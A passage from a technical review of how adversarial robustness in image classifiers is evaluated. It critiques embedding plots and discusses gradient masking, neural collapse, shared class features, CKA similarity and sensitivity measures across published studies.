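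On CIFAR-10, they reported 27.2% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), and 46.7% when they added adversarial training. They also looked for signs that the attacks were failing for technical reasons, and the results were those expected of working attacks: multi-step attacks worked better than one-step attacks, attacks with full access to the network worked better than attacks made on another network, and larger budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero.

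Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, then ran AutoAttack on a network trained with this defence. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy was 0.28%, compared with a reported 32.32%.

A network can have almost perfect clusters without being robust. Suppose a network classifies images by the sign of one hidden feature *h*, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5 for clean images of one class and between −0.5 and −0.1 for those of the other. Replacing *h* with tanh(50*h*), a steep S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, puts every clean image of the first class within 0.0001 of 1 and every clean image of the second within 0.0001 of −1. But tanh(50*h*) always has the same sign as *h*, so the network classifies every possible image as before, and exactly the same attacks succeed.

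The change would still make the network look more robust in a plot of attacked images. For values of *h* above about 0.2, the curve is so flat that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds its slope to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow and leaves the image where it started, in the middle of its own cluster.

Similarly, one of the networks that Croce and Hein tested had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and kept 79.67% under a gradient attack using the usual classification loss, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. The network's scores were so large that the loss gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant made the gradient attack work much better. An embedding plot of images from the original gradient attack would have shown nearly all of them with their own class. For 13 of 49 networks, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy more than ten percentage points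 below the published figure.

There is reason to doubt the plots of Hou and colleagues as well. They report 71.59% accuracy under PGD, well above the best CIFAR-10 result that Croce and Hein found at almost the same budget, 59.53%. Their accuracy was also only slightly higher under a one-step attack, at 73.93%, whereas ordinary adversarial training fell from 63.05% under the one-step attack to 48.96% under PGD. Such a small gap between the two attacks can mean that the multi-step attack isn't working properly. Hou and colleagues used only gradient attacks with the classification loss, so the true accuracy may be much lower, and their plots of attacked images may be too neat.

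Rozenberg and colleagues identified the underlying problem with using separation as a defence. The distance between classes matters only in relation to how far a small change to the image can move the hidden features. Write η for the smallest distance between the features of two images from different classes, and *J* for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. A change δ that fools the network then has to satisfy, approximately,

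$$\lVert\delta\rVert\ge\frac{\eta}{\lVert J(x)\rVert}$$

A network with η = 10 and ‖*J*‖ = 100 has a bound of 0.1, while one with η = 2 and ‖*J*‖ = 5 has a bound of 0.4. The first network's classes are five times as far apart, but a change a quarter as large may be enough to fool it. The bound is only a rough guide because it treats the network as linear around the image, and because an attack usually needs to reach only the decision boundary, which is closer than the nearest image of the other class.

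Neither a t-SNE plot of clean images nor the Davies–Bouldin index contains information about *J*. MadNet's training therefore separates the classes and also penalises large derivatives. Under PGD attacks with a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, MadNet scored 55.2% without adversarial training, compared with 39.3% for the defence of Mustafa and colleagues. But these results also came from ten-step attacks, and the Mustafa defence later failed almost completely under AutoAttack, so the comparison is weak evidence that MadNet is robust. The argument for dividing by sensitivity doesn't depend on this result.

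### What a usable figure needs

Most of these problems have practical remedies, although few of the plots in defence papers use more than one or two of them:

- Both networks should have the same images, the same kind of layer and the same settings, and the images should include ones that the networks misclassify. The caption should give the perplexity, the starting arrangement and any use of PCA. Valentim and colleagues report all three.
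- The comparison should hold across several perplexities and random seeds. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* proposes combining many runs, so that viewers can see which points and clusters are uncertain. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* offers a way to flag badly placed points and choose settings. Its authors developed it for cells, but the same idea could be tried on hidden features.
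- Clean and attacked images from one network belong in a single run. If they come from separate runs, the plot cannot show whether an attack moved an image.
- The attack should target the complete network shown in the figure, and the caption should state the budget and the accuracy under a strong set of attacks such as AutoAttack.
- An underfitted standard network, like Zhang and Zhu's control for saliency maps, helps to separate the effect of robustness from the effect of accuracy.
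- Any claim about distance or tightness needs a number from the full hidden features, such as the silhouette score. (The next section covers measures of similarity between networks, and M-PHATE, a plotting method that follows hidden features through training.) Statistical tests on the plotted coordinates are a poor substitute, because t-SNE has already rearranged the data to bring out groups.

An impostor dataset is another good test. Researchers can add a large constant to all the squared distances between hidden features, construct points with the new distances, and run t-SNE again. If the plot looks the same even though the silhouette score has fallen to almost zero, readers can see how little the gaps between clusters mean.

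The plots are still a quick way to find patterns worth measuring. For example, a plot might show attacked images of trucks among the automobiles. Rozenberg and colleagues tested this kind of pattern directly in a standard ResNet-56. They measured the distances between the average hidden features of the CIFAR-10 classes and found that automobiles were closest to trucks, and cats closest to dogs. When they attacked the network without choosing a target class, it often mistook trucks for automobiles and dogs for cats.

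## Measuring hidden features without a plot

Researchers can check most claims based on embedding plots against the full hidden features. They can measure how far an attack moves an image, how tightly a class clusters, which features two classes share, and whether two networks arrange the same images similarly. This avoids t-SNE's distortions, as long as they don't take the measurements from another embedding's coordinates. The measures also miss some properties of the features, and they sometimes rank the same networks differently.

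### How far an attack moves the features

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks, each on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Three networks had standard training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination.

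All three attacks take a single step along the gradient *g* of the loss and differ only in how they scale it:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \delta_{\ell_2}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad \delta_{\ell_\infty}=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_\infty}$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel by the full ε that an ℓ∞ budget allows. The attack labelled ℓ∞ is much weaker because it changes the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less. With a gradient of (4, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.7. The ℓ∞ attack changes the pixels by 0.1, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025 and raises the loss by about 0.48.

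Ismalej and colleagues then compared the hidden features of 1,000 clean test images with those of their attacked versions, using three measures:

- Normalised displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked features, divided by the median distance between two clean images.
- Distribution distance is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²), which measures how different the clean and attacked features are as two clouds of points.
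- Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among their ten nearest clean images.

MMD² does not depend on which attacked point belongs to which clean image. If an attack swapped the features of the 1s and the 7s, the overall distribution of features would hardly change, so MMD² would be close to zero even though displacement would be large.

The ℓ∞-trained network looked best on accuracy under the attack used in its own training, because its accuracy fell the least from clean to attacked images. But it came last of the three defended types on the geometric measures, with an average displacement of 0.153 at the second-highest budget and a neighbour recovery of only 55%. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite ways on accuracy and geometry.

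The accuracies at that budget suggest a simpler explanation:

| Training | Clean | FGSM attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.3% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 76.6% |
| FGSM | 90.7% | 72.1% | 66.8% | 86.6% |
| ℓ2 | 91.6% | 68.4% | 69.6% | 86.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 90.9% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 82.1% |
| *Average ℓ2 length of the change* | | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The ℓ∞-trained network was given the easiest test. FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack had the same nominal ε, but FGSM's changes were four times as long, and even the standard network kept 76.6% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. When all the networks are tested on the same attack, the ℓ∞-trained one is the least accurate of the three defended types under every attack, including the ℓ∞ attack. In that comparison, accuracy and geometry broadly agree, and the ℓ∞-trained network probably did worst on both because it was trained against the weakest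 attack. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest matching attack budgets by the size of the change actually applied.

Some disagreement between displacement and loss of accuracy remains after this correction. Under the FGSM attack at the highest budget, ℓ∞ training reduced displacement by 28% compared with standard training, but reduced the loss of accuracy by only 16%. FGSM training reduced displacement by 50% and the loss of accuracy by 62%. Feature displacement is therefore only a rough guide to how many images cross a decision boundary.

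### Raw features and M-PHATE coordinates

The main geometric results come from a three-dimensional embedding rather than from the 64 hidden features. PHATE links images that have similar features in a graph, follows random walks over the graph, and places images close together if walks from them tend to reach the same places. M-PHATE connects several such graphs, or slices. Its inventors used one slice per training epoch to follow hidden units over time. Ismalej and colleagues follow test images instead, and for their measurements they use one slice of clean images and one of attacked images. An image's two versions have a link of strength

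$$\exp\!\big(-(d_i/\sigma)^2\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between them and σ is the average of these distances for that network.

This scaling can remove what the displacement score should measure. Suppose an attack shifts every image's features by the same amount in the same direction. Every $d_i$ then equals σ, so every link has a strength of $e^{-1}$, regardless of the size of the shift. Distances within each slice do not change either, so a tiny shift and an enormous one produce the same graph and therefore the same embedding. Real attacks move different images in different directions, which the embedding partly registers, but it is still an unreliable measure of displacement.

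An appendix repeats the measurements on the raw features, and some results change a lot. For the ℓ∞-trained network under its own attack at the second-highest budget, neighbour recovery was 84% in the embedding and 100% in the raw features. For the standard network under FGSM at the second-lowest budget, recovery was 78% in the embedding and 100% in the raw features. Much of the apparent damage to neighbourhoods therefore came from reducing 64 dimensions to three.

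The ranking can change too, as it did for MMD² under the ℓ2 attack at the highest budget:

| Training | Raw features | M-PHATE coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| FGSM | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |

By this measure, the ℓ∞-trained network was the worst of the defended types in the embedding and the best in the raw features. Under FGSM it was the worst in the raw features as well, so the result depends on both the attack and the space. The networks were also very small, and all the attacks were one-step. The FGSM-trained network may have learned to resist mainly FGSM, since it did worse under the ℓ2 attack even though the ℓ2 changes were shorter.

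### Neural collapse

The tightness of clusters can be measured without an embedding. If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the features in its last hidden layer often settle into a pattern called neural collapse. All the images of a class gather at nearly the same point, and the class centres lie at equal distances from their common mean and at equal angles to each other. For *C* classes, the cosine of that angle is −1/(*C* − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes, whose centres form an equilateral triangle, and about 96° for ten.

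In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), Su, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely networks approach this pattern, with and without attacks. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network for 400 epochs, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The standard networks collapsed as expected, and random noise of the same variance as the attack made almost no difference. A PGD attack of 8/255 on the same training images destroyed the pattern and reduced accuracy to zero. The features of most attacked images ended up almost exactly in the direction of another class's centre, rather than between clusters, though at varying distances from the common mean. These networks are a real example of the problem illustrated earlier with a steep curve, since their clusters on clean images are close to ideal by any measure of separation but they have no robustness to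 the attack.

After adversarial training, clean and attacked training images both collapsed, and their class centres coincided, though the attacked images were more spread out around the centres. Two further results count against the idea that the network is robust because attacked images stay in tight, well-spaced clusters.

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when a network's predictions differ between clean and attacked images. It also produces robust networks, and both parts of its loss approached zero. But the spread within classes was about ten times as large as after ordinary adversarial training, and the class centres never reached equal angles, so robustness does not require collapse.

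The other comes from test images, where robust accuracy was below 40% and the features of attacked images did not form the pattern. Even clean test images were further from collapse in robust networks than in standard ones. Perfect clusters of training images show that the network has fitted its training set, so an embedding plot made from them could make the network look much better than it is.

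Su and colleagues also tested earlier layers, classifying each image by the nearest class centre using one layer's features at a time. In a standard network's early layers, this method correctly classified roughly 40% of the attacked images from both the training and test sets, although the full network got nearly all of them wrong. This supports the general trend in Valentim and colleagues' t-SNE plots, in which attacked images stayed with their clean versions in early layers and left them later. The early layers of robust networks scored lower, but the scores are not comparable because the robust networks were tested on different attacks, made specifically against them.

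### Features shared between classes

In a fully collapsed network, cats are as far from dogs as from ships, even though cats and dogs both have fur. Trucks and automobiles similarly share wheels. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) argue in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that robust networks benefit from such shared features and lose them if training goes on too long.

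Their measure uses the weights of the final layer as well as the hidden features. If $g_j(x)$ is the value of hidden feature *j* for image *x*, and $W_{ij}$ is that feature's weight for class *i*, then the products

$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\;\dots,\;g_n(x)W_{in}\big)$$

show how much each feature adds to the score of class *i*. Wei and colleagues average these lists over attacked test images of each class, then compute the cosine similarity between every two classes. Adding up the positive similarities gives a score that can reach 90 for ten classes, since it counts each pair twice.

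The table shows this score for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with accuracy under attack in brackets. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

| Stage of training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
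| End of training | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end of training, while accuracy under attack fell by five points. Similarity also fell with ℓ2 training, on two other datasets and in a vision transformer. With soft labels, which give some probability to similar classes, neither similarity nor accuracy under attack fell much. But similarity alone does not determine robustness, since at every budget the network shared more features at epoch 10 than at the end of training but was less robust at epoch 10.

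To show why training might discard useful features, Wei and colleagues analyse a simple case with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. All the features have an average strength of μ when present, with noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier gives a weight of $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to each shared one. A feature shared with one rival cannot separate the class from that rival, but it does separate it from the other. Under an attack of size ε, the class's lead over any one rival then averages

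$$(w_1+w_2)(\mu-2\varepsilon)$$

with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. Raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ doubles the average lead but raises the noise by only 41%, so the shared features make errors rarer.

The training loss in this example depends on the closest rival, so the shared features contribute only the smaller of two noisy values, which averages μ − σ/√π. If 2ε exceeds this average, training sets $w_2$ to zero even though a positive weight would give better accuracy under attack. With μ = σ = 1, this happens when ε is above about 0.22. The example makes the mechanism plausible, though a real network has many more features and learns them all from data.

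It is fairly well supported that robust networks share more features between classes at their best checkpoint than after overfitting, but less certain that they share more than standard networks do. Wei and colleagues report clearly lower scores for standard networks than for adversarially trained ones, which they say generally score above 20. But they used clean images for the standard networks and attacked images for the robust ones. An attack pushes an image's features towards another class, which could by itself raise the similarity between classes. Their robust network also scored only 9.0 at the end of training.

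Wei and colleagues also show Grad-CAM maps for six images. On a photograph of a car, the map covers the whole car, including its wheels, at the best checkpoint, but only the roof at the end of training. The similarity scores are better evidence than these maps, because Wei and colleagues chose images that the network classified correctly at the best checkpoint and wrongly at the end, and because a class activation map cannot identify features.

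An embedding plot coloured by class can miss shared features. Suppose three hidden features respond to wheels, car roofs and cargo beds. In one network, automobiles have average features of (4, 3, 0) and trucks (4, 0, 3). In another, which ignores wheels, they have (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The distance between the classes is 4.2 in both networks, so both plots can show the same two clusters. However, if all the weights are 1, the similarity between the classes is 16/25 = 0.64 in the first network and zero in the second. The wheel feature also moves both classes away from cats and birds, but t-SNE preserves distances between clusters least well. The plot also leaves out the final layer's weights, so it cannot show whether the network uses a shared feature in its decision.

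The two studies' results may also differ partly because they examined networks at different points in training. Su and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, until the network fitted even the attacked training images perfectly, and found that the spacing between classes did not reflect their similarity. Wei and colleagues found the most sharing around the 108th of 200 epochs. A researcher who compares a standard and a robust network should therefore report when training stopped, because results for the same robust network can change as training continues.

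### Centred kernel alignment

Two networks have different hidden units, so nobody can compare their features one by one. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of the images instead. Let *R* be a table with one row per image and one column per hidden feature of the first network, and *R*′ the same for the second, with each column shifted to an average of zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R')=\frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

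where the subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one network's features are a rotated, mirrored or rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if every feature of one is uncorrelated with every feature of the other. An embedding plot offers no such number.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which features vary most, which may not be the ones that determine a network's output. Suppose two networks each have two features. The first feature is the same in both and has a standard deviation of 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and the networks' versions of it are uncorrelated with each other and with the first feature. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. If the final layers use only the second feature, the two networks can still produce unrelated outputs.

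The CKA score can also change heavily when a network's behaviour barely changes, as Davari and colleagues (2022) showed by altering networks' features in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, cite earlier work reporting that a few images can dominate the score and that, in early layers, it may depend mostly on which images the researcher chose.

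In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare the layers of robust and standard networks. They found that the layers of robust networks are less specialised and lack the "block structure" of standard networks, in which long runs of layers resemble each other. The block structure may partly reflect a few images dominating the score, so its absence does not necessarily mean that robust networks treat most images differently. They also found that overfitting in robust training mainly affects the deeper layers, which fits the loss of shared features that Wei and colleagues measured in the last layer.

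Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) claimed in *If You’ve Trained One You’ve Trained Them All* that robust networks of different architectures learn much the same features. Klabunde and colleagues retested this with CKA and three other similarity measures, using networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. On the full ImageNet, all four measures rose with the training budget, so the result there does not depend on CKA's particular faults. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the only measure that rose was the one based on whether images keep the same ten nearest neighbours.

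As the budget rose, two robust networks gave the same answer to an ordinary photograph less often. On ImageNet, the hidden features were slightly more similar, by three of the four measures, for photographs on which the networks disagreed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, most robust networks agreed more often than before, and more often than standard networks, although the new layers were less accurate. Similar hidden features, or similar embedding plots of them, therefore do not guarantee similar decisions.

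### Images rebuilt from hidden features

CKA can also overestimate similarity because features of real objects occur together. Dogs have both fur and floppy ears, so a network that detects only fur and one that detects only ears arrange photographs of dogs in much the same way. To separate such features, Jones and colleagues used image inversion, the procedure behind Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset. Starting from a seed image *s* of another class, it matches the hidden features *h* of a target image *x*:

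$$\min_{s}\;\frac{\lVert h(s)-h(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h(x)\rVert_2}$$

If the network detects only fur, the adjusted image should gain fur but no ears, so a network that detects ears should fail to match the target.

Image inversion also shows what features encode more directly than an embedding plot does. Engstrom and colleagues used it this way in 2019, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, and reported that the features of robust networks are approximately invertible, meaning that one can recover a recognisable image from them. Klabunde and colleagues show examples from two ImageNet architectures. With the standard networks, the adjusted image still looked almost exactly like the seed, although its hidden features nearly matched the target's. With the robust networks, a seed adjusted to match a fish acquired the fish's fins and texture but not its dark background.

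A plot of hidden features would put the adjusted image on top of the target for both the robust and the standard network. The plot would not show that, for the standard network, the two images look nothing alike to a person.

The test partly measures robustness again. A standard network's features change a lot when the pixels change slightly, so the search can match the target without visibly altering the picture. A robust network's features change slowly, which forces the search to make large changes. Those changes look like fins, which is an additional finding because they could have been large and meaningless. A standard network's features may still contain information about the fish, even though the search fails to produce one. The target photograph would match perfectly, but the search first finds a match closer to the starting picture.

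Klabunde and colleagues found that, on such adjusted images, robust networks' hidden features and answers both agreed more as the budget rose, in all the datasets tested. Answers on ordinary photographs show the opposite trend. One possible reason is that ordinary photographs offer several clues at once, which two robust networks may weigh differently, while an adjusted image contains mainly the clues that one network detects.

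Findings also differ somewhat on how robust networks relate to standard ones. Jones and colleagues describe the features of the two kinds of network as highly entangled, and a post on their method, *a better index of similarity*, reports that as a network becomes more robust, it becomes more similar to networks of every other architecture, however robust those networks are. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measures invariances, the changes to an image that leave a network's features the same. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks shared many invariances, but pairs in which only one network was adversarially trained shared fewer.

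Both results could be right. If a standard network uses fur and faint patterns, and a robust one uses only fur, they share a feature, but only the robust network is unaffected by changes to the faint patterns.

### Sensitivity with the architecture held fixed

None of these similarity scores measures how quickly features change when the image changes, which is what an attack exploits. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, compare networks by this sensitivity. If *J*(*x*) is the matrix of derivatives of the hidden features with respect to small changes in image *x*, their summary of a network is

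$$G=\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]$$

The number $v^{\top}Gv$ is the average squared distance that a small change *v* moves the features. Adding the same constant to the features of half the images and of their slightly altered copies can change CKA, but it doesn't change any derivative, so *G* stays the same.

In their robustness experiment, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used only ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, so architecture cannot explain the differences. Ten networks had standard training and fifteen had robust training, five each with PGD, TRADES and MART (another variant of adversarial training). The researchers looked for small, smooth warps of the image to which one group was much more sensitive than the other. They chose the warps using some of the networks and a set of training images, then tested them on the remaining networks with test images. The score compares how much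 the two groups' confidence margins fell under these warps, and zero means no difference.

| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

In the three comparisons with standard training, the chosen warps separated the groups better than random warps and two other controls. This is good evidence that the difference carries over to new images and new networks. The evidence also goes beyond an embedding plot, because the researchers changed the image and measured the effect on the network's scores. The robust methods differed much less from each other, although TRADES and PGD produced very different clusters in the study by Su and colleagues. Two networks can evidently arrange their training images differently and still respond similarly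 to small warps.

It is less clear that standard and robust networks are sensitive to different *kinds* of warp. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani chose the warps by subtracting one group's *G* from the other's, which also captures differences in overall sensitivity. Suppose one group's features move three times as far as the other's under every warp. Its *G* is then nine times as large, and the method would still find warps that separate the groups, although both respond most to the same warps. The paper defines a *G* scaled to the same total for every network, which would remove this effect, but the main comparison uses the unscaled *G*.

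CKA correctly matched corresponding layers in independently trained networks 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the best sensitivity measure. CKA distances also separated the standard ResNet-18s from the robust ones well, so measuring sensitivity is not a general replacement for CKA. Its main advantage is that it yields specific changes to an image that a researcher can then test.
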